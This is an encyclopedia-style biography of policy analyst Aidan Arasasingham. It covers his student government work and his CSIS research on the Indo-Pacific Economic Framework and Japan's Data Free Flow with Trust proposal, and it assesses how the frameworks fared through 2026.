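# Aidan Arasasingham: career and work on Indo-Pacific trade and data policy

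## From UCLA to the CSIS Economics Program

Aidan Arasasingham is an American policy analyst and law student. In 2022 and 2023 he worked in the Economics Program of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a nonprofit policy research organization in Washington, D.C., where he wrote about US economic strategy in Asia and the rules for moving data across borders. As of late 2026 he is in his final year at New York University School of Law.

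He is early in his career, so the public record of it is thin. He wrote a few CSIS publications, the main ones with more senior colleagues. The two most important are an April 2022 brief that draws on interviews with officials from more than a dozen Indo-Pacific governments and a 2023 brief on a Japanese proposal for cross-border data. The student newspaper of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) covered his time in student government, and NYU has put short biographies of him online. In law school, he helped compile a timeline of US military strikes.

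### Education and student government

Arasasingham has a bachelor's degree in global studies from UCLA, magna cum laude, and a master's degree in international political economy from the London School of Economics, according to NYU Law's *2026–2027 Lederman Fellows* page. The biography in the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *RCLS Student Scholars Program* adds that he earned the master's with distinction. Neither page dates the degrees. He was about to start his fourth year at UCLA in August 2020, so he probably graduated in 2021. He may have studied in London during the 2023–2024 academic year, since he was at CSIS in the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023 and must have started law school in 2024.

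At UCLA, Arasasingham was external vice president of the Undergraduate Students Association Council, the campus student government. The external vice president lobbies state and regional government on students' behalf and sits on the board of the University of California Student Association, which represents students across the university system. In August 2020, the board unanimously elected him its president (Gupta, 2020, *UC Student Association unanimously elects USAC EVP Aidan Arasasingham as president*). Only the external vice presidents of the nine undergraduate campuses have a vote.

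He had chaired the association's government relations work the year before, and in his student posts he had helped in the search for a new president of the university. He told Gupta that he wanted closer ties with labor unions, community groups and student associations elsewhere in the country, and that he wanted the association to be funded more like a union. He also expected the pandemic to leave more students short of housing and food. These were his plans at the start of the term, and the coverage of how the year went is about his UCLA office, not the statewide one. In the Daily Bruin's *Officer Evaluation* (2021), the editorial board graded him "excellent" on his goals, their execution, engagement with students and transparency. The board had doubted he could carry out the 20 platforms he campaigned on, but it found that he and his staff had completed almost all of them. The evaluation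 is a very warm student editorial, though the board was at least revising its own earlier skepticism.

### Work at CSIS

The author notes in CSIS publications are the best evidence for Arasasingham's job titles there. *Regional Perspectives on the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework*, from April 2022, lists him as program coordinator and research assistant with the Economics Program. He was a research associate by spring 2023, when he co-wrote CSIS's *Operationalizing Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT)*. CSIS now lists him as a former research associate. The notes do not show when he arrived or left.

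Arasasingham wrote both briefs with Matthew Goodman, then senior vice president for economics at CSIS. Goodman is listed first on the 2022 brief and Arasasingham on the 2023 one. That may reflect Arasasingham's larger share of the work as he moved up, though the order of names is weak evidence of who wrote what. The Japan External Trade Organization, Japan's trade promotion agency, funded both briefs. Its support is especially relevant to the 2023 brief, which covers a Japanese government initiative and directs most of its advice to Tokyo. CSIS takes no policy positions and attributes all views to the authors.

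In May 2022, when the Biden administration launched its economic framework for the region, Arasasingham and Goodman began publishing with two other colleagues, Emily Benson and William Reinsch. Reinsch held the Scholl Chair in International Business, a separate CSIS program on trade, and Benson was an associate fellow there. Shortly after the launch, the four published CSIS's *Unpacking the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework Launch*, a set of questions and answers. Reinsch then used a shorter version for his regular column, CSIS's *Quick Take on the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework Launch* (2022), where he gave the clearest statement of Arasasingham's contribution to a joint piece by naming him and Benson as the original's two primary authors.

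Benson was the associate fellow named in those notes. Readers might also confuse Arasasingham with Aidan Powers-Riggs, whose CSIS staff page lists him as an associate fellow for China Studies with the CSIS iDeas Lab.

Before law school, Arasasingham also worked for the majority staff of the US House Homeland Security Committee. The Reiss Center biography lists the job without dates or duties.

### Law school

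At NYU his interests widened from trade policy to banking and national security law. In May 2025 the law school's Reiss Center on Law and Security (2025) named him a student scholar for 2025–26. He spent the summer after his first year as a law clerk at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the summer after his second at the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore. He has also studied US and EU banking law as a junior scholar and worked as a research assistant to the law professor Linda Silberman. In 2026–27 he is editor-in-chief of the NYU Annual Survey of American Law, a student-edited quarterly that covers legal developments for practicing lawyers.

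*Timeline of Vessel Strikes and Related Actions* (2025), his one notable later publication, is a running record of US attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, a subject unrelated to trade. Just Security, an online forum for national security law, credits the timeline to him, Jeremy Chin and Margaret Lin in its collection of legal analysis, *U.S. Lethal Strikes on Suspected Drug Traffickers*. The November 6, 2025 version listed 16 strikes and 67 reported deaths. The timeline also covers administration officials' statements about the strikes and Congress's attempts to respond to them.

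His NYU entry for 2026–27 lists no job after graduation, and none of his biographies mentions a post in AI policy.

### The Indo-Pacific Economic Framework

Arasasingham's work at CSIS was mostly about the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity (IPEF), a US-led initiative with countries in Asia and the Pacific. President Biden proposed the framework in October 2021 and launched it in Tokyo on May 23, 2022.

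The United States led the negotiation of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact among countries around the Pacific, but withdrew in 2017 under President Trump. The other eleven members turned it into the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP). The Yeutter Institute's *What Should U.S. Economic Diplomacy Look Like in the Indo-Pacific?* puts the CPTPP's share of world output at about 13 percent. The Biden administration said that it would not try to join and proposed IPEF for the region instead.

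Twelve countries joined the United States at the launch: Australia, Brunei, India, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Fiji joined a few days later, bringing the total to 14. Together they account for over 40 percent of the global economy, according to CSIS's *Domestic Perspectives on IPEF's Digital Economy Component*.

The administration divided the work into four "pillars" and gave each one a lead agency.

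| Pillar | Name at the launch | What it covered | Lead US agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Connected Economy | Labor, environment and climate, digital economy, agriculture, transparency and good regulatory practices, competition policy, trade facilitation | Office of the US Trade Representative |
| Supply chains | Resilient Economy | Keeping supplies of goods moving through disruptions | Department of Commerce |
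| Infrastructure and clean energy | Clean Economy | Infrastructure, clean energy, cuts in carbon emissions | Department of Commerce |
| Tax and anti-corruption | Fair Economy | Tax and measures against corruption | Department of Commerce |

A government could choose which pillars to join, but it had to commit to everything in each pillar it joined. This rule mattered most for trade, where a country that wanted simpler customs procedures would also have to negotiate over labor and data. The trade pillar later grew from seven topics to nine, adding "inclusivity" and "technical assistance and economic cooperation."

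### Why it was not a conventional trade agreement

In an ordinary trade negotiation, each side makes offers and requests. A government that wants its partner to adopt stricter labor rules might offer to cut its own tariff on the partner's clothing exports. The usual offer, and generally the most attractive one, is market access, which means lowering tariffs or taking similar steps to make it easier for foreign goods and services to enter. Each government weighs what it gives up against what it gets, and the agreement is a bargain both accept.

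The United States excluded market access from IPEF from the start, so it had to offer partners something else in return for its ambitious requests. In their launch analysis for CSIS, Arasasingham, Benson, Goodman and Reinsch saw this as a serious weakness because, without the promise of greater access to the US market, partners lost a significant incentive to accept high US standards.

The other large difference was the role of Congress. The administration planned IPEF as one or more executive agreements, which a president can conclude without a congressional vote. The four authors gave the administration credit for avoiding a ratification fight at home. But they also saw a drawback, because Congress would have to approve any deal that lowered US tariffs, and a president who does not intend to ask for its approval is in effect telling other governments not to expect much.

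The framework was still not purely voluntary. Goodman and Arasasingham noted in their April brief for CSIS that the US Trade Representative expected commitments in the trade pillar to be binding under international law. But binding commitments can still lack a procedure for dealing with a country that breaks them, and the launch analysis listed the lack of enforcement mechanisms among IPEF's drawbacks. The launch committed no country to anything, and the White House fact sheet did not mention negotiations. The launch analysis interpreted the soft wording as a concession to attract more participants.

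They thought IPEF might still become as ambitious as the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, which had given the administration useful cooperation without tariff cuts, but with a wider set of partners. The comparison is generous, and they qualified it, noting that the Americans and Europeans already had common objectives and long practice in negotiating with each other, while the IPEF countries ranged from Japan to Vietnam and had less to gain. At a ministerial meeting in Detroit in 2023, negotiators settled the substance of IPEF's first agreement, on supply chains, though CSIS's *Assessing IPEF's New Supply Chains Agreement* left open how binding it would be. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) counted IPEF among the Biden administration's results abroad, which it judged more limited than those at home.

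### Digital trade rules and data localization

Because IPEF did not cover tariffs, the digital part of its trade pillar became unusually important. Digital trade rules are international commitments on data flows, privacy, online services and related matters. The United States already had some in its 2019 agreement with Japan and in its trade pact with Mexico and Canada. For richer partners such as Singapore, regional digital rules were one of the better reasons to join IPEF.

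CSIS's experts disagreed about how to use that appeal. The Economics Program, where Goodman and Arasasingham worked, wanted a separate digital pillar so that the more advanced economies could reach an early agreement without waiting for the others. The Scholl Chair, where Benson and Reinsch worked, objected that this would remove one of the trade pillar's main attractions for those economies. All four signed the launch analysis, which simply reported the disagreement. The administration kept digital trade in the trade pillar, for much the same reason the Scholl Chair gave.

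Much of the argument over digital rules is about data localization, a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country where it was collected. Such a law may require a company to run servers in that country, or to keep its customer records there, separate from the rest of its business. Goodman and Arasasingham wrote in their 2023 brief for CSIS that the number of these measures worldwide doubled between 2017 and 2021. American negotiators had traditionally tried to prohibit them.

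US businesses regard data localization as a trade barrier like any other. The CSIS brief on domestic perspectives cites an estimate from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that each one-point increase in a country's data restrictiveness score leaves its gross trade output 7 percent lower after five years. That is a very large effect, and it depends on how restrictiveness is scored. Most of the American labor unions and consumer advocates CSIS interviewed said they did not oppose cross-border data flows as such. They worried that the United States had not yet passed adequate privacy law, and that a treaty banning localization would take that option away from Congress before it had decided whether it needed it.

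## What Asian governments wanted from the US economic framework, 2022

Between January and March 2022, when the Biden administration had published little about IPEF, Goodman and Arasasingham asked the governments it hoped to recruit what they thought of the idea. They interviewed representatives of more than a dozen Indo-Pacific embassies in Washington, individually and in groups. They also consulted officials in the region's capitals, American diplomats posted there, and current and former US officials from the White House, the State and Commerce departments, and the Office of the US Trade Representative. CSIS published their brief in April, a month before IPEF's launch in Tokyo.

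The governments ranged from rich allies to developing countries in East, Southeast and South Asia and Oceania. Goodman and Arasasingham name none of the officials they quote, describing them only in phrases such as "an embassy representative from a major Southeast Asian developing country." Officials speak more freely when they are not named, but readers cannot tell whether three quotations come from three embassies or one. Goodman and Arasasingham did not draw a systematic sample, and they report most findings with words like "many" and "several" instead of counts. The officials also had a reason to complain, because a negotiation was coming and telling a Washington think tank that the American offer was too small was an easy way to ask for a bigger one. The brief is therefore better evidence of what these governments wanted Washington to hear than of what they would eventually accept.

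### What the officials said

Every government welcomed IPEF as a sign that the United States was taking an interest in the region's economy again. But many, especially the CPTPP members, would have preferred the United States to join the CPTPP or something like it, and several hoped IPEF would be a first step back toward such an agreement.

They also wanted a broad membership. Even close US partners said that a framework of "the usual suspects" (Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore) would fail. Officials from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a bloc of ten countries, wanted the United States to invite all ten, though they accepted that Myanmar's human rights record ruled it out. Japan and Australia wanted India in for strategic reasons, but some Asian governments resented it for dragging out the talks on the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership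 (RCEP), a trade pact that includes China, for nearly eight years and then leaving. Several governments opposed including Taiwan. They thought it might qualify on economic grounds but feared that its membership would anger China and force them to choose sides.

Many of the officials did not understand what IPEF was. The administration had told them that it was not a trade agreement, yet it seemed to involve 18 months of parallel negotiations and several agreements at the end. Asian governments had also noticed that the administration described IPEF to them as a partnership and to Americans as a way to compete with China. Negotiating with two lead agencies in Washington would take up their ministries' time and staff. One Southeast Asian embassy doubted that the framework would add anything to its existing bilateral channels. Several governments felt that they had received a take-it-or-leave-it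 offer. The administration replied that countries could help shape each pillar, even if they joined after the launch.

The main complaint was about the balance of the deal. Nearly all the governments told Goodman and Arasasingham of CSIS that the United States was asking for much more than it was offering. They were worried about a different request in each of the four pillars:

- On trade, they expected a long list of American demands, with labor and digital rules the most difficult.
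- On supply chains, some suspected that Washington wanted them to tighten export controls against China.
- On clean energy, some expected pressure for deeper carbon cuts that they could not afford without help.
- On tax and corruption, they did not see what remained to be done on corporate tax, since almost all of them had already agreed to a global minimum rate. Some officials from countries with serious corruption admitted that their governments would rather not discuss the subject.

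One official said that the government needed "ammo" to defend the framework at home and had none. Governments could also turn to RCEP or to China's Belt and Road Initiative, which finances infrastructure abroad.

The officials did see some benefits in the framework. Several developing countries hoped that companies leaving China would move factories to them, and others wanted protection from shortages like those the pandemic had caused. Several governments wanted cheap clean energy if they had help paying for it.

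Asian governments also doubted that IPEF would last, because the United States had withdrawn from the Trans-Pacific Partnership and another president could do the same to IPEF. Their doubt grew because no senior official in Washington was clearly in charge of the framework.

### How a digital request looked from the other side

A hypothetical request illustrates the value of market access. A developing country requires companies to store its citizens' data on local servers, and American negotiators ask it to drop this data localization rule and promise not to introduce another.

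To agree, the government has to change its law, which may require a vote in its legislature even though the American side doesn't need one. It also has to persuade its regulators, who may have few staff and little experience of digital trade, to give up a means of control.

Vietnam gets no cut in US tariffs on its exports, such as shirts, in return for signing the framework. Vietnam had accepted the Trans-Pacific Partnership's rules on labor, the environment and state-owned companies because that deal gave it better access to the US market for its clothing, footwear and fish. Goodman used this example in a June 2022 article for CSIS that ThePrint, an Indian news site, republished.

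One official said that their government would worry if the digital commitments were binding but could take part if they were "building blocks." Many South and Southeast Asian governments were willing to help write nonbinding principles in exchange for training and investment. The richer economies already had similar rules and wanted them to apply across a wider market.

In their CSIS brief, Goodman and Arasasingham pointed to models such as the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Singapore, New Zealand and Chile signed in 2020. They mentioned artificial intelligence in passing, along with competition and talent, as an emerging issue for digital agreements to address.

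### Five recommendations

Goodman and Arasasingham accepted that the administration would not offer market access, although they called this a serious obstacle. Their advice was about how to make the framework work without it:

1. Offer better incentives in every pillar, such as simpler customs procedures, help for small businesses that sell online, and money for clean energy and infrastructure. US development agencies would need the funds to make these offers credible.
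2. Aim for a wide membership. Washington should invite countries to a launch event where they could comment on the agenda, without making them accept it first. Smaller groups could then negotiate the more ambitious rules.
3. Take digital issues out of the trade pillar and give them their own.
4. Show that the framework will last, for instance through a bipartisan resolution in Congress. The two authors conceded that this would reassure partners less than an agreement that Congress had approved.
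5. Put one senior White House official or cabinet member in charge.

The fifth idea came from *Filling In the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework*, a January 2022 CSIS paper by Goodman and Reinsch, which the brief credits. The paper, which Arasasingham did not co-write, also argued for congressional approval at greater length.

The Diplomat published a short version of the brief that April, titled *Regional Partners Seek Clarity on Biden's Indo-Pacific Economic Framework*. A closing note attributes the research to a recent CSIS paper "by the co-authors," and the interviews it describes match those in the brief, so Goodman and Arasasingham almost certainly wrote the article. It repeats the brief's findings but omits the five numbered recommendations, and it is slightly more optimistic, describing none of the concerns as insurmountable.

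### The dispute over market access

The administration refused to cut tariffs both for political reasons and on principle. Don Graves, the deputy commerce secretary, said that market access agreements were "things that we can't do right now," given the politics in Congress. Katherine Tai, the US trade representative, argued that governments had been wrong to assume that freer trade was always better. In her view, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had exposed the weakness of that assumption, and trade rules should reward companies for more than efficiency. *The United States Launches the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity* (2022), an account published for the American Society of International Law, quotes both officials.

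Tai also described past free trade agreements as "20th century tools" that had helped some industries, hurt others and made supply chains more fragile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity (IPEF)* (2024). Economists have generally found that the gains from freer trade exceed the losses to the industries and regions it hurts, according to the same report. US officials said IPEF could still make exporting easier by reducing barriers other than tariffs. That was a benefit, but none of those interviewed for the brief saw any incentive that would make up for the lack of market access.

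In the article republished by ThePrint, Goodman wrote that the administration's theory that Congress had no appetite for trade "has not been tested." Congress had approved a new trade agreement with Mexico and Canada by comfortable bipartisan margins as recently as January 2020, and polls showed most Americans thought trade was good for growth. He also thought other governments would doubt an executive agreement because it would lack the force of US law and the next president could drop it.

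The 2020 vote is weaker evidence than Goodman suggested. That agreement replaced an existing one with two neighbors whose goods already entered the United States mostly tariff-free. A vote to open the market to Vietnamese clothing would have been much harder to win. Atman Trivedi, a contributor to the Atlantic Council's *Experts react*, thought that tariff-cutting agreements lacked enough support in Congress. But a group of Republican senators complained that IPEF would fail without market access, and some Democrats objected that the administration was bypassing Congress's authority over trade. Goodman's point still stood, because the administration never put the question to a vote.

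Mark Linscott, another contributor to the Atlantic Council collection, argued that an ordinary free trade agreement would have served the United States better. Such an agreement covers market access, rules and cooperation, while IPEF covered only the last two. It could also have included newer subjects, such as supply chains and clean energy, so leaving out tariffs did not allow IPEF to cover more. Goodman and Reinsch had similarly written in January that joining a comprehensive regional agreement would be best for American interests. The economic argument is persuasive, but it only helps a president who can get the agreement through Congress, and the two sides disagreed about whether that was possible.

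### The launch in May 2022

The brief had argued that IPEF would look like a failure unless it attracted at least two or three of the five larger emerging economies in ASEAN. All five joined at the launch. So did India and Brunei, although Goodman and Arasasingham had reported only weeks earlier that the administration had little interest in inviting Brunei. Cutler and Wester (2022), in *ASPI Note*, called the turnout a major accomplishment that had looked doubtful a few weeks before.

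Arasasingham, Benson, Goodman and Reinsch wrote in their launch analysis for CSIS that the United States had succeeded by the brief's measure, but that the countries had committed only to a first round of discussions about what to negotiate. The shorter version in Reinsch's CSIS column also called the low barriers to entry a success "at least for now."

Goodman thought that the White House had won over hesitant governments by dropping its demand for commitments in advance. This is close to what the brief had recommended, but there is no evidence that the brief caused the change. The Washington Examiner's *The Indo-Pacific Economic Framework is launched — sort of* credits the change to pressure from India and argues that the administration diluted its goals to attract more members. A 2022 article in The Diplomat pointed out that signing up required almost nothing of governments, so they could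 join and wait to see what came of it. Goodman and Reinsch had warned in January that the administration might have to choose between many members with weak commitments and fewer members with strong ones, and at the launch it chose the former.

Taiwan wanted to join, and 250 members of Congress supported it, but the administration left it out to avoid losing the Southeast and South Asian governments that did not want to antagonize Beijing. Interviewees had predicted this quite precisely. Washington pursued a separate trade initiative with Taiwan. The administration also did not invite Canada, Mexico, Peru or Chile, which the brief had recommended including, and announced another partnership for the Americas in June.

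By September 2022, every member had joined every pillar, except India, which stayed out of the trade pillar. The brief had reported some officials' concern that the tax and corruption pillar might put countries off the whole framework, but this did not happen.

### How the trade pillar failed

Digital issues stayed in the trade pillar, against the brief's advice. In November 2023, just as the members were due to finish their agreements, the US trade representative paused the digital talks. According to the Congressional Research Service, her office wanted room to make domestic policy and more time to consult within the government on subjects such as data flows. The members never concluded the trade pillar. They disagreed about digital and labor rules, and so did policymakers in Washington.

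This was partly what Goodman and Arasasingham had feared. They had warned that digital rules could stall in the larger trade negotiation, and the developing countries they interviewed had already objected to binding ones. But they had called digital rules arguably the top American priority in the region, and they did not foresee that the United States itself would stop the talks. A separate digital pillar would have run into the same problem unless its members had finished before November 2023. They might have, since the most willing countries already had similar agreements with each other.

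The rest of the trade pillar had opponents in Congress too. Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, called it "unacceptable" and said he was glad it was not moving forward (The National, *The US is indicating it may not be serious about trade*, 2023). He opposed the pillar even though it cut no tariffs, which counts against Goodman's optimism about Congress, at least for Democrats from manufacturing states. His opposition also makes it hard to blame the failure only on the lack of incentives for Asian governments to make concessions, since the American side could not agree on what it wanted.

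By January 2024, partners were losing interest. Marc Mealy of the US-ASEAN Business Council said at a CSIS panel that IPEF needed concrete, commercially useful results to keep their attention, particularly in Southeast Asia (Ji (2024), in *Nations in Biden’s Indo-Pacific ‘framework’ are losing interest, trade group official warns*).

### The agreements that survived

The other three pillars did better. The supply chain agreement took effect in February 2024. It created a council to plan for shortages in important industries, a network for responding to crises and a board for labor complaints. Members signed agreements on clean energy and on tax and corruption that June, and both took effect in October. The clean energy agreement came with a fund and an investor forum, where members presented priority projects worth $23 billion. This was the kind of practical offer the brief had called for,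 although presenting the projects did not guarantee money to build them.

These were also the easier subjects. The agreements have no dispute settlement like a free trade agreement's, so a government risked less by signing. Palit and Faridi (2025), in *IPEF Regulations and their Impact on the Economic Security of the Indo-Pacific*, attribute much of the fast progress to the pandemic, which had made supply shortages an urgent problem for everyone. Late in Biden's term, a White House official was still proposing new incentives to win more support for the framework. The administration also kept leadership split between the trade representative and the Commerce Department, despite the advice to appoint one coordinator.

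The doubts about IPEF's durability proved well founded. Donald Trump promised to leave the framework, and after his election in November 2024, Fulcrum's *Should Southeast Asia Try to Pick Up the Pieces On IPEF?* predicted he would withdraw almost as soon as he took office. Instead, his administration mostly ignored it. In October 2025, South Korea hosted an exercise for members to practice responding to a shortage of critical minerals. The US government would not discuss its role, according to Inside Trade's *Indo-Pacific Economic Framework news* (2025).

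In May 2026, the Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, still counted the United States among IPEF's 14 members. But it thought IPEF had "little practical role in the near term" because Trump preferred high tariffs and quick deals with individual countries, according to Outlook Business' *IPEF Losing Relevance Under Trump's Aggressive Trade Strategy*. The agreements remain in force, but the trade pillar is unfinished and the United States does most of its trade work outside IPEF.

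Trump's new bilateral trade deals often include promises to cooperate on supply chains, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking Trump’s Trade Deals*. On October 31, 2026, the foreign ministers of the Quad countries (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) pledged to build more reliable supply chains through the group (Shalal (2026), *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions*). When Goodman and Arasasingham did their interviews in 2022, India had seemed to prefer bilateral talks and small groups like the Quad. Tariffs are also back in the negotiations. In November 2026, Trump announced a proposed trade agreement with Thailand, an IPEF member, that includes a tariff pledge and $2.6 billion in farm deals. The two governments had not signed it as of November 17 (International Business Times (2026), *Trump Announces Thailand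 Tariff Pledge. $2.6 Billion In Farm Deals*).

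## Rules for cross-border data, 2023

After asking foreign governments what they wanted from IPEF, Goodman and Arasasingham studied the debate in the United States. Between October 2022 and January 2023, they and two colleagues, Benson and Reinsch, interviewed companies, trade associations, labor unions, civil society groups, members of Congress and congressional staff about the framework's digital rules. CSIS published their brief in January 2023 and lists the four authors alphabetically.

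The authors put the number of stakeholders at "nearly" three dozen in their summary and "over" three dozen in the main text. They quote the stakeholders anonymously, as in the 2022 brief.

### The American dispute

Business groups wanted binding rules for free data flows and told the authors they had "no higher priority" in IPEF. The interest went well beyond software companies. One large company kept its worldwide data in a single US state and needed to get records out of Asian markets to check that its products were safe. Businesses opposed limits on data flows, data localization, and any requirement to give governments their algorithms or source code (the text in which programmers write software). They saw the US agreements with Japan and with Mexico and Canada as a minimum. (The brief credits a letter making this point to the US Department of Commerce, probably a slip for the US Chamber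 of Commerce, the business lobby.)

The unions and consumer advocates thought the US government should keep all of those measures available. If a trade agreement protected algorithms from disclosure, for example, a foreign government could object that it was broken by a later US law letting inspectors examine the algorithm an employer uses to fire workers. The earlier agreements have exceptions, but the unions considered them too few and too narrow. An official from a labor federation called the problem "a policy space issue." Some unions also feared that free data flows would help companies move call center jobs to countries with low labor standards.

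Several senior Democrats in Congress had called for strong digital rules, including Senate Finance Committee chair Ron Wyden. But this support was shallow. Many members and their staff knew little about the subject, and several House staffers said constituents rarely raised it.

Interviewees agreed more about newer subjects. Nearly all were concerned about the responsible use of artificial intelligence, and one union official brought up Amazon's use of AI to hire and fire workers. The authors hoped to build common ground on this, although companies wanted principles friendlier to innovation than the European or Chinese rules, and unions wanted protection from the companies' software.

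The authors made six recommendations:

1. Pass a federal privacy law while negotiating IPEF's digital rules.
2. Promote democratic values online, including human rights and the right to organize a union.
3. Aim for free data flows, building on the earlier agreements, while remaining sensitive to concerns at home.
4. Develop common approaches to AI, software that manages workers, and the collection of biometric data.
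5. Invest in digital skills and internet access in the United States as well as in Asia.
6. Consult business and labor more closely, and submit IPEF to Congress for approval.

The privacy law was the best of these ideas, because the lack of one was a main reason the unions wanted to keep their options open. The third recommendation does not address the hard question of whether a trade agreement should prohibit data localization or leave it available to Congress. The obvious compromise was a prohibition with wider exceptions, but the authors did not propose any. They concluded that business, labor and Congress all wanted an "affirmative digital agenda," which was too optimistic given what their interviewees had told them.

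### Japan's proposal

Arasasingham and Goodman's next brief for CSIS was about Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT), Japan's proposal to let data cross borders while protecting privacy, security and intellectual property. Abe Shinzo, then prime minister, introduced it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019. G20 leaders endorsed it in Osaka that June, though India did not. Their declaration also called for respect for domestic legal frameworks, so a government could sign it and keep its data localization law.

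The G20 includes China and Russia, and most of the later work took place in the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies. In April 2021, G7 ministers adopted a roadmap with four subjects: data localization, cooperation between regulators, government access to data, and data sharing in priority sectors. An action plan in May 2022 kept all four and put more emphasis on interoperability and digital trade. Japan also included the idea in its trade agreements with the United States and Britain.

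Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and wanted to turn the concept into an institution. Arasasingham and Goodman wrote their brief shortly before the digital ministers met in Gunma prefecture at the end of April. They thought the alternative was a world divided among China's model of state control, Europe's heavy regulation and an American model without a comprehensive privacy law.

### The trade track and the regulatory track

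The Japanese government had two ways to put DFFT into practice. One was the trade track, in which governments would write data rules into trade agreements. Arasasingham and Goodman thought this was easiest between two like-minded countries. Larger negotiations were harder and were split among the World Trade Organization (WTO), the G20, the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), none of which was in charge. After hearing from the unions, Arasasingham and Goodman also predicted that the United States was unlikely to support DFFT through binding trade rules "for the foreseeable future."

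On the regulatory track, governments would keep their own laws and work to make them compatible, partly with software that helps companies comply. The authors rejected harmonization, or giving every country the same rules, as impossible because each country's rules depend on its culture, business conditions and legal precedents. They preferred interoperability, in which governments agree on shared principles and recognize each other's safeguards.

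Their best working example was the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a certification system that began in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. The United States, Japan and several other members were trying to make it global. *How the G7 Can Use “Data Free Flow With Trust”* (2023), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), explains how it works. A company applies for a certificate, and an outside reviewer checks its practices against requirements that the participating governments have approved. The company can then use the certificate to show that it protects personal data wherever that data goes. National regulators still enforce the rules and set the penalties, so no country has to adopt another's privacy law.

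The system had two weaknesses. Few companies had signed up, and the European Union, which has its own strict privacy law, did not accept the certificate as equivalent. ITIF cites a study that found a 61 percent overlap between the system's requirements and the relevant European ones, compared with 67 percent for Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending European data to the United States. The European Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield despite that overlap, so a high percentage gives little assurance that Europe will accept a system. Arasasingham and Goodman recognized that the gap between Europe and the United States would be a problem for DFFT even within the G7.

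### Choosing an institution

The two authors wanted one organization to coordinate all this work. They considered the OECD a strong candidate because it included every G7 country and had long experience with data policy. In December 2022 it had also adopted a declaration on when police and intelligence agencies may obtain personal data from companies, and the authors saw this as a model for further agreements. But the OECD had only 38 members, far fewer than the WTO.

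The other option was a looser forum of data regulators, similar to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates work on the global financial system. Such a forum could include more countries but would lack the OECD's staff and experience. Arasasingham and Goodman leaned toward the OECD but did not rule out the forum.

They gave Japan five recommendations:

1. Get the G7 to agree on a definition of "trust," and decide which kinds of data DFFT should cover first.
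2. Make national systems interoperable instead of trying to make them identical.
3. Build on existing work, especially the privacy certification system and the OECD declaration.
4. Choose a single international organization to coordinate DFFT, with a permanent secretariat, a body for governments and an advisory body that includes outside experts and companies.
5. Ask governments, businesses, researchers and civil society groups around the world for their views.

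### How well the advice held up

The first recommendation is the most important and the least developed. The authors wanted a definition of trust that covered privacy and security without ruling out different national systems, but they did not offer one. Any precise wording would have forced a choice. If trust means meeting European privacy standards, the United States might not qualify. If a company certificate is enough, Europe would have to accept a system it has so far avoided.

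The G7 did not make that choice either. In their declaration of April 30, 2023, the G7 digital ministers agreed that trust should be built through laws, voluntary frameworks, standards, technologies "and other means," but they did not specify how much protection is enough. The OECD's *Fostering cross-border data flows with trust* describes DFFT as giving data the "desired" oversight and protection after it crosses a border, which leaves the same question open. This vagueness probably made agreement easier, but it also made progress hard to measure.

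The fourth recommendation did much better. The ministers endorsed a new body, the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP), and G7 leaders confirmed the decision in Hiroshima in May. Arasasingham and Goodman deserve only limited credit, because they were largely recommending the Japanese government's own plan. As they themselves reported, Tokyo already wanted a secretariat at an existing organization such as the OECD, along with a group that included companies and experts.

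That makes the Japan External Trade Organization's funding of the brief relevant. The Japanese embassy had also supported the January CSIS brief on the American dispute. There is no evidence that any of the funders influenced the text, and the authors were frank about how vague "trust" was. But they treated DFFT as worth pursuing from the start and focused on how Japan could make it succeed. They gave little argument that the G7 did not need the project.

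### Criticism from ITIF

Nigel Cory, who wrote the July 2023 paper for ITIF, was more impatient. He criticized the G7 and did not discuss the CSIS brief. Four years after Davos, he wrote, the leading digital economies still could not show what DFFT meant in practice. He blamed the United States for having no strategy for the global digital economy and the European Union for using the DFFT label to promote its own privacy law. He also reported that policymakers admitted in private that DFFT was largely defined by opposition to China.

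Cory agreed with Arasasingham and Goodman about interoperability, privacy certification and the OECD, but disagreed about who should take part in the new body. He wanted it to be mainly a forum for G7 governments, with companies and civil society joining where needed, because otherwise it might become "another unproductive talk shop." Arasasingham and Goodman thought wide participation was necessary to build trust.

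Companies often rely on standard contract clauses when they send personal data abroad, and Cory counted at least 20 sets of these clauses, covering transfers from 71 countries. He also found that 74 countries had some process for listing foreign jurisdictions they considered safe, often with unclear criteria. He suggested that DFFT countries agree on common clauses and criteria, which could make a practical difference to companies. In the business consultations for the OECD's *Moving forward on data free flow with trust*, companies likewise asked for transparent and predictable rules.

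### The United States changes its position

The trade track soon lost its most powerful supporter, the United States. In October 2023, US Trade Representative Katherine Tai withdrew proposals that the Trump administration had made at the WTO in 2019, which would have protected cross-border data flows and prohibited data localization and mandatory reviews of source code. Her office said it wanted to give Congress room to regulate big technology companies (Lawder, 2023, *US drops digital trade demands at WTO*).

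The announcement came on October 25 in talks among 90 WTO members, according to *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The administration had paused similar proposals in IPEF earlier that month. According to the alert, it explained the WTO decision by saying that the debates needed "enough policy space," the same phrase the labor official had used in the January brief. The phrase is common in trade policy, so the match does not show where Tai got it, but the administration had clearly moved toward the unions' side of the dispute.

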